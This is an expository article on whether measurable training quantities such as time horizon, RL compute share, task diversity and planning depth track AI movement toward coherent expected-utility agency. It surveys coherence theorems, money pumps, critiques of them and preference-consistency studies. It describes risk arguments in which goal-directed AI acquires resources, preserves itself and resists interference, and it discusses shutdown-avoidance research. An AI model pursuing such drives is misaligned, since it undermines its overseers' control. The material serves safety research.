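# Which Measurable Training Quantities Track Movement Toward Coherent Agency

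## The question, the candidate quantities and the test each must pass

A system has coherent agency if its choices fit together like those of an expected-utility maximizer. Such a maximizer has one fixed utility function, which assigns higher numbers to outcomes it prefers, and it always chooses the option with the highest probability-weighted utility. People meet this standard only roughly, so it is more useful to speak of preference coherence, the degree to which a system's choices fit this pattern.

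Some forecasts of AI risk assume that continued training makes AI systems more coherent in this sense, perhaps without limit. Developers already record how much computation each training stage used, which tasks the model practised on, and how long a task the finished model can complete. If one of these measures rose reliably with coherence, forecasters could use it to check the assumption.

### Why forecasters want a measurable sign

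A well-known argument that advanced AI is dangerous is based on coherence. The version in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, an essay by the research group AI Impacts, starts from the claim that anything with preferences does best by giving outcomes consistent values and maximizing the expected total. A system that does this pursues goals. If it is also very capable, it will tend to achieve them, and people lose out where their goals differ from the system's. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happens. A sufficiently goal-directed agent tends to acquire resources, preserve itself and resist interference, because these help with almost any objective. The assessment excludes systems that are merely unpredictable.

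The argument therefore depends on more than capability. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Hot Mess of AI* that the usual misalignment scenario requires a system that has the wrong objective and remains a coherent optimizer over a long horizon. Without that coherence, failures look more like industrial accidents, which call for different precautions.

A system with inconsistent preferences can lose things it values. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) infers from this some pressure toward coherence, but allows that the pressure may act "for all we know, so weakly as to be often irrelevant". The strength of the pressure has to be measured, because theory gives only its direction.

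Training loss and benchmark scores, the numbers developers watch most closely, do not help much in tracking movement toward coherent agency. Training loss measures how badly a model predicts its training data, and it falls smoothly as models grow. Hägele and colleagues trained networks of increasing size to imitate an optimizer, a procedure that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical function. Loss fell along a clean power law. But when the networks ran on their own, with each step feeding the next, variation between attempts accounted for a larger share of the error in larger networks, relative to consistent mistakes. The loss curve did not show this change. Benchmark scores have the same limitation. On a general-knowledge test, larger models in the Qwen3 family got more of the hardest questions right, while the share of their error that came from variation stayed level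 or rose (the trend was noisy).

Safety evaluations have only partly filled the gap. Uuk and colleagues complain that many of them report performance numbers without connecting them to loss of control. Their review covers 19 studies of eight properties, including agency, and grades the evidence for loss of control as "weakly plausible", which is not an estimate of its probability. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for assessments of capability and of propensity, meaning how often and why a system uses an ability that undermines control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, and those who wait may leave society exposed. A quantity that developers could measure during training would ease that dilemma, provided it tracked movement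 toward coherent agency.

### The stages of training

A language model is a network with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. In pretraining, developers adjust these parameters on a vast body of text so that the network predicts each next word, or piece of a word, more accurately. The result is called a base model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares how two models respond to the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which had further training, answers in two sentences and stops.

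That further training is called post-training, which means all training after pretraining. Part of it is imitation, in which the model learns from example answers. The part that matters most for coherence is reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a scoring rule gives the attempt a number called the reward, and the training algorithm changes the model's parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The reward may come from a second model that predicts human judgements of quality, or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. One complete attempt is called an episode. An episode can be a single reply from a chatbot or a long chain of actions by an agent, which is a model that works in a loop with tools such as a code editor.

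The policy is the model regarded as a rule for acting: given a situation, it assigns a probability to each possible action. Reinforcement learning searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} r_t\right]$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The expression resembles expected utility, and it is easy to read too much into that. It describes what the training algorithm selects for. The policy that comes out is whatever behaviour earned reward on the training tasks, and it may or may not amount to the pursuit of one goal anywhere else. Hägele and colleagues add that language models before reinforcement learning are not optimizers at all, so any optimizing behaviour has to come from training.

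A checkpoint is a copy of a model's parameters saved during training. Developers can run the same test on checkpoints from before and after a given stage, and they learn more from this than from comparing any number of unrelated models.

### Four candidate quantities

Four quantities are natural candidates for tracking movement toward coherent agency. Time horizon is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Long tasks seem to require steady pursuit of an aim. RL compute share is the fraction of a model's total training compute spent on reinforcement learning, which rewards results. Task diversity is the number and variety of tasks and environments in training. A model trained on very many tasks may do better with general aims than with separate habits. Planning depth is how many steps ahead a network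 internally represents future outcomes and uses them to choose its current output, which a maximizer would presumably have to do in some form.

RL compute share, task diversity and the length of training episodes are training inputs, which developers set before the run begins. Time horizon and planning depth are model measurements, which require a checkpoint to test. Episode length and time horizon are easy to confuse because both concern long tasks, but a developer can choose to double episode length, and this may not lengthen the time horizon. Time horizon is also different from the length of time an agent runs. METR devised the measure, and its running record, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, defines it by the difficulty of the task for a human expert. The record also notes that agents usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do.

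### Coherence within a task and across contexts

Suppose an agent spends a week moving a hospital's records to a new database. It puts safety ahead of speed whenever the two conflict, so it tests every batch, keeps backups and delays the launch by a day when one check fails. The following week it does the same job for another hospital, under the same instructions, but skips the tests and deletes the backups to finish early. The agent has within-task coherence, because it works steadily toward one aim in each week. It lacks cross-context coherence, which is the pursuit of the same aims, with the same trade-offs, across different tasks, prompts and occasions. The instructions matter because, if the second hospital had asked for speed above all, both weeks would be consistent with the single aim of doing what the client wants.

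Risk arguments depend mostly on cross-context coherence. A system that gathers resources in one task for use in another, or whose many copies work toward a common goal, needs aims that stay the same across tasks. Within-task coherence can still lead to harm, and to more harm as tasks get longer, but the harm ends with the task unless something carries over to later tasks.

Time horizon is much closer to the within-task kind. METR counts a task as long only if nobody could trivially split it into independent pieces, so a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems still count as one-hour tasks. Its model of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes new problems that make sense only in light of earlier attempts. A high score on such tasks is no evidence that the agent would make the same trade-offs next week.

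People also want AI systems to be coherent across contexts. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, argue that nobody can trust an agent whose choice in one situation doesn't help predict its choice in a similar one, and that coherent values are probably necessary for safe behaviour outside training conditions. Whether a rise in coherence is good or bad news would therefore depend on whether the system's aims are good.

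### The four questions

Each candidate faces the same four questions.

1. Can developers measure it during training? Inputs pass easily. Measurements may be slow and expensive: METR launches about 1,000 runs for each model it evaluates, has people review suspected cheating, and typically needs at least one to two weeks.

2. Is it rising? The answer depends on having a test that is hard enough. In May 2026 METR warned that time horizons above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks, and in November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported both fast improvement and growing difficulty in measuring it.

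3. Does a direct measure of coherence rise with it when other things are fixed? A direct measure examines the choices or the errors themselves. It might ask whether a model's preferences stay consistent when the options change slightly, or whether repeated attempts at one problem fail in the same way.

4. Is its limit a maximizer of one fixed utility function? The limit is the kind of system that training would approach if the quantity grew without bound or reached its maximum. A system with an unlimited time horizon could finish any task that anyone gave it and still serve a different aim each time. There is some evidence that several aims can hide behind an orderly average. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested seven models on four tasks and found that a mixture of several preference orderings often explained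 the models' inconsistencies better than a single utility did.

A candidate that is measurable and growing but passes no other test is only a trend in AI development. The question about direct measures is the hardest to answer, because almost everything about AI models is increasing at the same time.

### Why trends over time cannot separate the candidates

The figures below are invented. They describe four successive models from one developer, with a coherence score out of 100.

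| Model | Time horizon | RL compute share | Training tasks | Planning depth | Coherence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 minutes | 5% | 100 | 1 step | 40 |
| B | 1 hour | 10% | 1,000 | 2 steps | 50 |
| C | 4 hours | 20% | 10,000 | 3 steps | 60 |
| D | 16 hours | 40% | 100,000 | 4 steps | 70 |

Coherence rises by ten points for every quadrupling of the time horizon, every doubling of RL compute share, every tenfold increase in training tasks and every extra step of planning. Each of these four rules fits the table perfectly on its own, as does any weighted average of them, but they can predict different scores for the next model. If the developer builds model E with ten times as many tasks as D and the same RL compute share, the rule based on tasks predicts a score of 80 and the rule based on compute share predicts 70. This problem is called confounding. When several possible causes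 change together, a trend cannot show which of them raises coherence, or whether some unlisted cause, such as model size, explains all the changes.

In real models, more spending on reinforcement learning tends to come with more training environments and longer time horizons, because the tasks used to measure time horizons are mostly of a kind that suits reinforcement learning. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found recent acceleration concentrated in programming and mathematics, where automatic checking makes reinforcement learning easy to apply. METR's time-horizon tasks are mostly software tasks with automatic scoring, and one of the measure's developers notes that anything that can be graded automatically can become a training environment (METR, 2026).

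Comparisons within one model family can separate the candidate quantities. If the developer kept the checkpoint of model D from just before reinforcement learning, and it scores 68, then D had 28 points of its 30-point lead over A before that stage began. If the checkpoint scores 42 instead, reinforcement learning accounts for nearly the whole lead, but the developer would still need another run, with the same compute spread over fewer tasks, to separate the effect of compute share from that of task diversity.

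Researchers have made comparisons of this type by varying model size, adding post-training, or switching on reasoning, so that the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. The Qwen3 comparison above varied size within one architecture and kept the questions the same. Ajayi and colleagues varied all three factors. They used statements in seven versions, ordered from least to most desirable, and set each version against the same rival statement. A model passed a case if its preference for the statement never fell as the versions became more desirable. GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest model in its family, passed 25.3% of cases with reasoning off and 58.2% with reasoning on. Because reasoning raised the pass rate by 33 points with every training input unchanged, anyone reporting a trend across models has to state which setting they used. The GLM-4.5 base checkpoint passed 10.1% of cases,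 and its post-trained version passed 79.5% with reasoning off.

Even these comparisons change more than one thing at a time. Ajayi and colleagues scored the GLM base checkpoint from its output probabilities and the post-trained model from its answers, so some of that large gap may come from the scoring method. They also warn that developers often train small models on the outputs of larger ones (distillation), so a small model may differ from a larger one in the same family in training as well as size. Post-training also increasingly includes direct training for consistency. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) describes methods that teach a model to behave the same way when prompts differ only in an irrelevant cue. If coherence rises after such training, the consistency training itself may be the cause, rather than the amount of reinforcement learning or the variety of tasks.

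Another problem with model measurements such as time horizon is that developers can't change them in isolation. Any change in training that lengthens the time horizon will alter other things too, so a comparison can show at most that time horizon and coherence respond to the same inputs. That might be enough for a forecaster, who can use time horizon to track coherence without assuming that it causes coherence. But time horizon is a reliable indicator only while developers keep training models in roughly the way they did when someone last checked it against coherence.

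## Expected-utility maximization and whether training pushes toward it

The standard for coherent preferences comes from a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. They proved that an agent meets four conditions, or axioms, on how it compares options if and only if it chooses as an expected-utility maximizer would. The theorem doesn't show that real agents meet these axioms, so forecasters who expect AI systems to meet them need a further argument. The usual one starts from the losses that incoherent agents can suffer.

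### The axioms and the theorem

The agent's options are lotteries, each of which gives every possible outcome some probability. A certain outcome is a lottery with probability 1. In symbols, $X \succ Y$ means that the agent strictly prefers X to Y, and $X \succsim Y$ means that it likes X at least as much as Y. The expression $pX + (1-p)Z$ stands for a lottery that yields X with probability $p$ and Z otherwise. The axioms cover all lotteries X, Y and Z:

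- Completeness: the agent can compare any two lotteries. Either $X \succsim Y$ or $Y \succsim X$, and if both hold, the agent is indifferent.
- Transitivity: preferences carry over along a chain. If $X \succsim Y$ and $Y \succsim Z$, then $X \succsim Z$.
- Continuity: no outcome is so good or so bad that the slightest chance of it outweighs everything else. If $X \succ Y \succ Z$, there are probabilities $p$ and $q$, both strictly between 0 and 1, with $pX + (1-p)Z \succ Y \succ qX + (1-q)Z$.
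- Independence: mixing the same third option into both sides does not change a preference. If $X \succ Y$ and $0 < p < 1$, then $pX + (1-p)Z \succ pY + (1-p)Z$.

The theorem is that preferences satisfy these four axioms if and only if some function $u$ assigns a number to each outcome $o$ so that

$$X \succsim Y \iff \sum_o P_X(o)\,u(o) \;\ge\; \sum_o P_Y(o)\,u(o)$$

where $P_X(o)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ under lottery X. The function is unique apart from its zero point and its unit, much like a temperature scale.

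Suppose a coding agent prefers a tested program to an untested one, and an untested program to none, and we assign utility 1 to a tested program and 0 to no program. If the agent is indifferent between a certain untested program and a lottery with a 70% chance of a tested program and a 30% chance of none, the untested program has utility 0.7. This value also determines choices the agent has never faced. For example, an even chance of a tested or an untested program has expected utility 0.85, while an 80% chance of a tested program and a 20% chance of none has expected utility 0.8, so an agent that maximizes expected utility must choose the first.

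People often violate the axioms. The economist Maurice Allais asked people to choose between 1 million for certain and a lottery with a 10% chance of 5 million, an 89% chance of 1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many take the certain million but also prefer a 10% chance of 5 million to an 11% chance of 1 million. If the utility of nothing is 0, the first choice implies that $0.11\,u(1\text{m}) > 0.10\,u(5\text{m})$, and the second implies the reverse. No utility function fits both choices, which together violate the independence axiom.

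### The money pump

To show what an agent can lose by breaking an axiom, AI Impacts describes one that prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to a quince, and a quince to an apple. Suppose it starts with an apple and 10 dollars, and would pay a dollar for any swap it likes. If it is offered a quince for the apple, then a pear for the quince, then an apple for the pear, it will accept each swap and end up with an apple and 7 dollars.

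| Trade | Fruit held | Dollars left |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Apple | 10 |
| Gives the apple and 1 dollar for a quince | Quince | 9 |
| Gives the quince and 1 dollar for a pear | Pear | 8 |
| Gives the pear and 1 dollar for an apple | Apple | 7 |

The agent welcomed every trade, and it now has its original apple and 3 dollars less. The trader can repeat the cycle. Philosophers call this a money pump. A maximizer of utility over fruit and money could not be exploited this way, because no utility function can rank an apple above a pear, a pear above a quince, and a quince above an apple.

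This simple pump works only on an agent that considers each offer without anticipating later ones. If the agent knew all three offers in advance, it would see that buying the pear leads to buying the apple, which leaves it with an apple and 7 dollars. It prefers a quince and 9 dollars, so it would stop after one trade. Philosophers have therefore designed more elaborate pumps to exploit agents that know every offer in advance.

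### From losses to a prediction about AI

The coherence argument turns such losses into a forecast. It needs the idea of a dominated strategy: one strategy dominates another if it is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. The fruit trader followed a dominated strategy, since refusing every trade would have left it with the same apple and more money. The philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT in *There are no coherence theorems*, sets out the argument roughly like this:

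1. There are theorems which show that an agent is liable to follow dominated strategies unless its choices can be represented as maximizing expected utility.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI systems will not follow dominated strategies.
3. Therefore sufficiently advanced AI systems will choose as if they maximized expected utility.

Training might push advanced systems toward expected-utility maximization because developers want capable systems, and a system that throws away what it values is less capable. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey written for mathematicians, treats this as a kind of selection, since an agent that trades around a cycle of preferences ends up poorer than it began. The survey also describes a more direct route, where developers use the reward in reinforcement learning to train toward an objective, though the trained agent may not adopt it.

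Thornley disputes the claim about theorems. He went through the few famous results its proponents tend to cite and checked what each one proves.

| Result | What it proves | Why it does not support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern, Savage and Bolker–Jeffrey theorems | Preferences that satisfy certain axioms can be represented as maximizing expected utility | They have nothing to do with dominated strategies |
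| Dutch book arguments | A bettor can lock an agent into a sure loss if its degrees of belief break the rules of probability | They constrain beliefs and leave preferences free |
| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that satisfy certain conditions behave like probabilities | It also concerns beliefs only |
| Complete class theorem | A policy escapes domination only if it maximizes expected utility under some probability distribution | It assumes complete and transitive preferences at the outset |

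The complete class theorem comes closest, but it assumes two of the axioms that the coherence argument is supposed to establish. Money-pump arguments might establish them, and the philosopher Johan Gustafsson uses such arguments in a 2022 book to defend all four axioms. However, these arguments rest on assumptions about how agents choose, and his arguments for transitivity, continuity and independence all assume completeness. The defense of all four axioms therefore depends largely on whether an agent with incomplete preferences can be money-pumped.

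### How an agent with incomplete preferences avoids the pump

An agent that always chooses when it has to can still have incomplete preferences. It can lack a strict preference between two options in two ways. It may be indifferent, in which case any small improvement to one option makes it prefer that option. Or it may have a preferential gap, where it still has no preference after a small improvement. EJT's example is a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Someone who cannot rank them may still be unable to after a dollar is added to the egg.

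Let A be the egg with a dollar, A⁻ the egg alone, and B the album. The agent prefers A to A⁻ and has a gap between B and each of the others. No utility function can represent these preferences. Since the agent has no strict preference between A and B, they would need equal utility, and so would B and A⁻. A and A⁻ would then have equal utility, but the agent prefers A to A⁻.

Now suppose a trader offers two swaps, and the agent knows about both in advance.

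1. The agent holds A and may swap it for B. It has no preference either way. Suppose it swaps.
2. The agent holds B and may swap it for A⁻. Again it has no preference.

If the agent swaps both times, it ends with the egg alone when it could have kept the egg and the dollar, which is a dominated outcome. But its preferences don't require the second swap, and EJT proposes a rule that forbids it. Under this rule, the agent never chooses anything strictly worse than an option it has already turned down. The agent turned down A when it took B, and A⁻ is worse than A, so it keeps the album. If it had refused the first swap, it would have kept A. By its own preferences, neither outcome is worse than anything else it could have had.

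EJT proves that the rule never makes the agent act against a preference, provided the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows the coming offers, and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the agent turns down X to reach a choice between Y and Z. It would do this only if at least one of the two was no worse than X. Now suppose the rule forbids Y because Y is worse than X. This would conflict with the agent's preferences only if it preferred Y to Z. But then, by transitivity, Z would also be worse than X, and the agent would never have turned X down.

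*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) cites work by Sami Petersen that develops this defence into a formal rule for choosing over time. Some researchers want AI systems to have incomplete preferences. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* describes an agent that ranks short courses of events against each other and long ones against each other, but has no preference between a short one and a long one. Researchers hope that such an agent would not give up anything to delay its own shutdown. It can act competently on its preferences, but no single utility function represents them.

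### Replies to the objection

Some of the replies are about terminology. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where the post appeared, pointed out that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is plainly about coherence in a looser sense. EJT accepts that usage but notes that such theorems don't support the claim that agents must maximize expected utility to avoid losses.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose essays did much to spread the coherence argument, replied that when an agent has no preference between two goods, a trader can swap them in whichever direction completes a money pump, and the agent has no reason to object. He argued that this point and the complete class theorem together provide the missing coherence theorem. He assumes that an agent with no preference will accept any swap, but the agent with the album has a reason to object because it remembers what it gave up. Yudkowsky also asked for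 a concrete example of a powerful system that steers the future, is not a maximizer and is not dominated. That is a fair request, and the examples in the exchange stayed abstract.

A subtler reply is that the rule gradually completes the agent's preferences. Once the agent has turned down B to keep A, it must refuse anything worse than B, so it appears to prefer A to those things. After enough varied choices, it will look like an agent with complete preferences. EJT agrees, but says this may take a very long time or never happen. Another participant suggests that such an agent behaves as if it picked a utility function at random before each game and followed it throughout.

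If that suggestion is right, it matters for forecasting. An agent that keeps no memory between tasks could use a different utility function in each one. It would waste nothing within any single task, and a trader who met it in only one task could not money-pump it, but it would still lack coherence across contexts.

The assumption that agents know their future offers is easier to challenge. Suppose an agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, but has a gap between X and Z, which violates transitivity. It takes Z when offered X or Z, then pays a penny to swap Z for Y and another to swap Y for X. It has paid two pennies for X, which it could have had free. With foresight, it would have chosen X at the start. Without foresight, EJT's rule would prevent the loss, but only by making the agent refuse to swap Z for Y, even though it prefers Y. In the discussion, EJT conceded that it may be too much to assume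 artificial agents have foresight, and that there may then be reason to expect their preferences to be transitive.

Thornley is right about the literal claim that none of the cited theorems shows that agents must maximize expected utility or else follow dominated strategies. The case for pressure against cyclic preferences is better supported, especially for agents that meet offers they did not foresee. But an agent could lose all its cyclic preferences, keep its preferential gaps, and never come to maximize a single utility function.

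### Utility over whole histories

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, made a different objection, which would apply even if the coherence argument succeeded. As AI Impacts reconstructs it, any behaviour maximizes some utility function, so we can't predict anything about a system from the fact that it maximizes expected utility.

The construction is short. Let $h$ be everything that has happened so far, $a$ the agent's next action, and $\pi(h)$ the action its policy takes after that history. Define

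$$U(h,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a = \pi(h) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

and add up these values over time. The agent scores 1 at every step, and no other policy can do better. The trick works for a creature that only twitches on the floor. It works for the fruit trader too, which may simply value paying for a quince, then a pear, then an apple, in that order. AI Impacts compares this to a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and pays again to fly home. The airline has not pumped anyone, because the traveller wanted the trip.

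A description that fits all behaviour cannot imply danger, since some behaviour is harmless. Shah argued that an argument for danger needs a premise about what the system cares about, which the theorems do not supply. Shah did not conclude that AI is safe.

The natural answer is to restrict what the utility function can depend on. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* does this in a deterministic setting where an agent moves between states and utility depends only on the final state. Suppose there are three rooms, the agent can move to any room at each step, and its policy is always to stay where it is. When it starts in room 1, it stays there instead of moving to room 2 or 3, so room 1 must be at least as good as either. The same reasoning applies to rooms 2 and 3, so the policy only fits a utility function that values all three rooms equally. A policy of going to room 2 from every room fits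 a utility function that ranks room 2 highest.

In general, a policy is consistent only with total indifference among final states if and only if its inconsistent choices link all those states, directly or through a chain. This result doesn't rely on a trader or money pump, but it assumes that only the final state has value. If rewards can also come along the way, Shah's construction applies again, because for any policy there is some set of rewards that makes it optimal. The theorem is therefore informative mainly about agents that act now to influence something much later, and its proof doesn't hold when the current state is uncertain.

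Even a utility function over world states can be too permissive, because if the state includes a full log of the agent's actions, the function can reward any history. Restricting the choice to simple functions addresses this. For example, an agent that makes 20 yes-or-no decisions has 1,048,576 possible sequences of answers. A utility function over histories can rank these in any order, so it can match any first ten decisions without constraining the next ten. A function of the number of yeses has only 21 values to assign, so if it fits the first ten decisions, it constrains the next ten somewhat. However, simplicity depends on the language used to describe the function, and people disagreed in the discussion of the toy theorem about how much freedom that leaves.

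These restrictions make expected-utility maximization a substantive claim again, but someone now has to show that trained systems care about simple facts far away in time, which coherence theorems can't show. One participant in the same discussion asked why a superintelligence should come from the restricted set at all. Training may be the reason, because developers reward results they can measure. But *Math for AI safety* describes a theory that could predict an agent's effective utility function from its training as a goal not yet achieved. Until such a theory exists, researchers have to check whether the restriction holds in actual systems.

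### A force toward coherence

Katja Grace of AI Impacts defends a weaker claim, which survives both objections. Coherence can matter for forecasting without being inevitable, as long as it makes some kinds of behaviour more likely than others. A system's internal preferences may also conflict with one another, even though an observer can always invent a utility function that fits its behaviour. Grace compares two parked cars, one with a couple enjoying a rest and the other with a couple arguing over whether to drive to the mountains or the sea. The cars look the same from outside, but the second will probably move once the couple settles the argument.

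Grace gives a more practical example, in which an assistant agrees to buy a gym membership for 5 dollars a week. It upgrades to one with morning classes for 7 dollars, then accepts a dollar off in return for using the gym only in the evenings. It is now paying 6 dollars for less than it could have had for 5. If the assistant wants its user to have money and a good membership, it and its developers have a reason to change how it makes such decisions.

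This pressure can act in three ways. The agent may reform its own preferences, developers or a training process may favour more coherent agents, or coherent agents may outcompete the rest. Grace expects the result to be more goal-directed behaviour as well. An agent that values a red ball at anywhere from 10 to 15 blue ones will probably settle on about 12. It is unlikely to start preferring one particular sequence of red and blue balls. An agent that stops undoing its own work also moves the world further in whatever direction it favours. Grace offers these as plausible hypotheses, without measurements to support them.

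According to AI Impacts, an agent can correct an inconsistency in its preferences only if it can detect the inconsistency, stands to lose enough from it to make correction a priority, sees the loss as a reason to change, and has the power to alter its preferences. Humans meet these conditions to some extent, yet after hundreds of thousands of years they still give inconsistent answers to Allais's question. This is only weak evidence about AI, because computers have sometimes made similar progress in far less time than evolution took.

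Keeping preferences coherent also takes resources. An agent that compares 1,000 outcomes in pairs has 499,500 comparisons to keep consistent, before it considers any gambles. *Math for AI safety* calls the classical theory's assumption of unlimited computation a serious drawback, because the theory requires exact updating of beliefs and a search over exponentially many courses of events. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* concludes that maximizing expected utility is not always the best use of limited resources, and cites the philosopher Adam Bales's point that its drawbacks can be considerable and its benefits small. Companies seem to accept the same trade-off. Their boards still vote by majority, even though a board that does so can prefer one plan to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first.

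If the force toward coherence depends on costs and gains, it should stop where the next improvement costs more than it saves. Suppose an inconsistency loses a system 1 dollar in every 100,000 tasks, and the system will perform 10 million tasks. Removing the inconsistency is worth 100 dollars. If the extra training costs 1,000 dollars, or makes the system worse at something more valuable, a sensible developer leaves the inconsistency alone. A larger deployment or cheaper training could make removing it worthwhile, so the stopping point can move as AI develops, though not necessarily all the way to perfect coherence.

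The same reasoning suggests that coherence should appear within tasks before it appears across contexts. When each training episode is scored separately, an agent that undoes its own work within an episode is penalized. But if it favours speed in one episode and caution in another, and both attempts score well, training puts little pressure on it to reconcile them. The pressure toward coherence should therefore be weaker across contexts than within tasks, unless the scoring rule enforces the same trade-offs everywhere. Direct tests of models' choices can check this prediction.

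### What a limit must have to count

A candidate quantity tracks movement toward coherent agency only if a system at the quantity's limit would be an expected-utility maximizer, in a sense that excludes some possible behavior. Meeting this condition requires three properties.

An expected-utility maximizer must have a single utility function. A system that needs several, because it has preferential gaps or switches between rankings, does not qualify, even if no one can exploit it with a money pump.

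The utility function must also stay fixed across contexts. New information may change the system's beliefs, but not its trade-offs between outcomes. Fitting a new function to each task measures, at most, coherence within each task.

Finally, the utility function must have a domain narrow enough for it to predict behaviour. The observer names the relevant outcomes in advance, such as money spent, tests passed or people harmed, and the function has to rank some of them above others. It must then predict choices that the observer did not use to fit it. A utility function over entire histories does not meet these requirements, and neither does one that ranks all outcomes equally.

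A perfectly obedient assistant that does each job as it comes does not count, under this definition, as maximizing "the user's instructions are carried out", however long or difficult the jobs become. This is a hard case because that looks like a single fixed aim. But an assistant that maximized it would disobey one user whenever that let it satisfy two others, and would seek out more users to obey. A utility function for that aim therefore predicts the wrong choices for an assistant that simply does the jobs it is given.

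## Consistency of a model's preferences across choices

The most direct way to measure preference coherence is to give a model many choices and check whether its answers are consistent with each other. Most researchers use choices between imagined outcomes, because a model can answer thousands of them for little money. In this work, a "preference" is only a pattern in a model's answers. The term does not imply that the model has feelings, and the pattern may or may not affect what the model does during a task.

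### Fitting a utility function to a model's answers

In forced-choice elicitation, a model must pick one of two options. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) described two states of the world, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and told the model to answer only "A" or "B". They asked each question 20 times, ten times in each order, and recorded each outcome's win rate, the share of times the model picked it.

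Win rates never fit a single ranking perfectly, so researchers fit a ranking with noise. In a random-utility model, the utility of an outcome varies a little each time the question comes up, and the chooser takes whichever outcome is higher at that moment. The Thurstonian version, which Mazeika and colleagues used, gives each outcome a normal distribution of utilities with its own mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. For two outcomes $x$ and $y$, let $d = \mu_x - \mu_y$ be the gap between the means, and let $s$ be the combined spread, with $s^2 = \sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2$. The chooser takes $x$ with probability

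$$\Phi(d/s)$$

where the function $\Phi$ turns a distance, measured in standard deviations, into a probability. Suppose three outcomes have means of 2, 1 and 0, and each has a variance of 1. The chooser takes the first over the second 76% of the time and the second over the third 76% of the time, so it must take the first over the third 92% of the time. No setting of the numbers allows a cycle in which each outcome beats the next more than half the time.

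Mazeika and colleagues used 500 outcomes, which form 124,750 pairs. They presented 8,965 of these pairs to the model, mostly ones whose estimated utilities were close or whose outcomes had appeared seldom. They then adjusted the means and variances of the utilities until the predicted win rates matched the observed ones, and tested the fitted utilities on randomly chosen held-out pairs. The better the utilities predict the answers on those pairs, the more coherent the answers are.

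### Coherence and capability in 23 models

The study covered 18 open-weight and 5 proprietary models. It compared four properties of the models' choices with their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge used as a rough measure of capability.

| Property of the choices | How it was measured | Correlation with MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Decisiveness | Average distance of win rates from an even split | 0.87 |
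| Cycles | Logarithm of the chance that three outcomes form a cycle | −0.79 |
| Utility fit | Accuracy of fitted utilities on held-out pairs | 0.76 |
| Expected-utility error | Gap between a lottery's utility and the average utility of its outcomes | −0.87 |

More capable models were more decisive, had fewer preference cycles and came closer to expected-utility behaviour. Fitted utilities predicted 92.0% of held-out choices for GPT-4o, compared with 50.3% for a program that answered at random, so the method does not find consistent preferences in random answers. Mazeika and colleagues report a cycle rate below 1% in the largest models, although the value they give for GPT-4o works out at about 2.5%.

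The expected-utility result is the most interesting of the four. The fitted utilities get their scale from how consistently the model chooses, so two outcomes are far apart if it almost always picks the same one. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's scale comes instead from choices between gambles. The fitting doesn't force the two scales to agree, but they agreed better in more capable models. The correlation with capability was weaker (−0.68) when the model had to work out the probabilities itself, for example in questions about a future election. A shrinking average error doesn't show that a model maximizes expected utility, however, because a model that merely placed each gamble somewhere between its best and worst outcomes would also avoid the largest errors.

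These correlations are confounded, like any comparison between unrelated models. Models with high MMLU scores tend to be larger and newer, with better data and more post-training. All the models on the study's list are chat models, so the results can't separate the effect of pretraining from that of post-training. Reading comprehension also improves with capability, which could explain part of the trend. A weak model that misreads one option in five will give inconsistent answers whatever its preferences are.

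### Preferences over seven-step ladders

Two outcomes drawn at random from the 500 are usually very different, so a rough ranking is enough to choose between them consistently. Ajayi and colleagues built a finer test from the same outcomes, using sets of seven versions of a statement that differ in one property. In one published example, the middle version is "A human is happy for ten minutes", the lowest describes a faint flicker of contentment, and the highest describes happiness more intense than any the person has felt before.

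Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 146 ladders, and GPT-5.5 checked whether each step was an improvement on the one below. The researchers compared every step of the 100 ladders that passed with the same 30 statements, running 20 trials for each pair, half in each order. This produced about 420,000 answers per model, forming 3,000 seven-point curves. A curve passes the main test, strict monotonicity, only if the win rate never falls from one step to the next.

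Across 16 model configurations, an average of 59.5% of curves passed. When models chose between two steps of the same ladder, they picked the higher one 97.3% of the time on average (excluding the base model, which has no such score), so the failures did not come from confusion about which step was better. They arose when models compared the steps with an unrelated option. For instance, when GLM-4.5's post-trained version compared the happiness ladder with saving one alligator from death, its win rate for happiness dropped twice on the way up the ladder.

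The table shows how reasoning changed the results. "Trend" is the share of curves in which the model chose the ladder statement more often at higher steps, according to the Jonckheere–Terpstra test.

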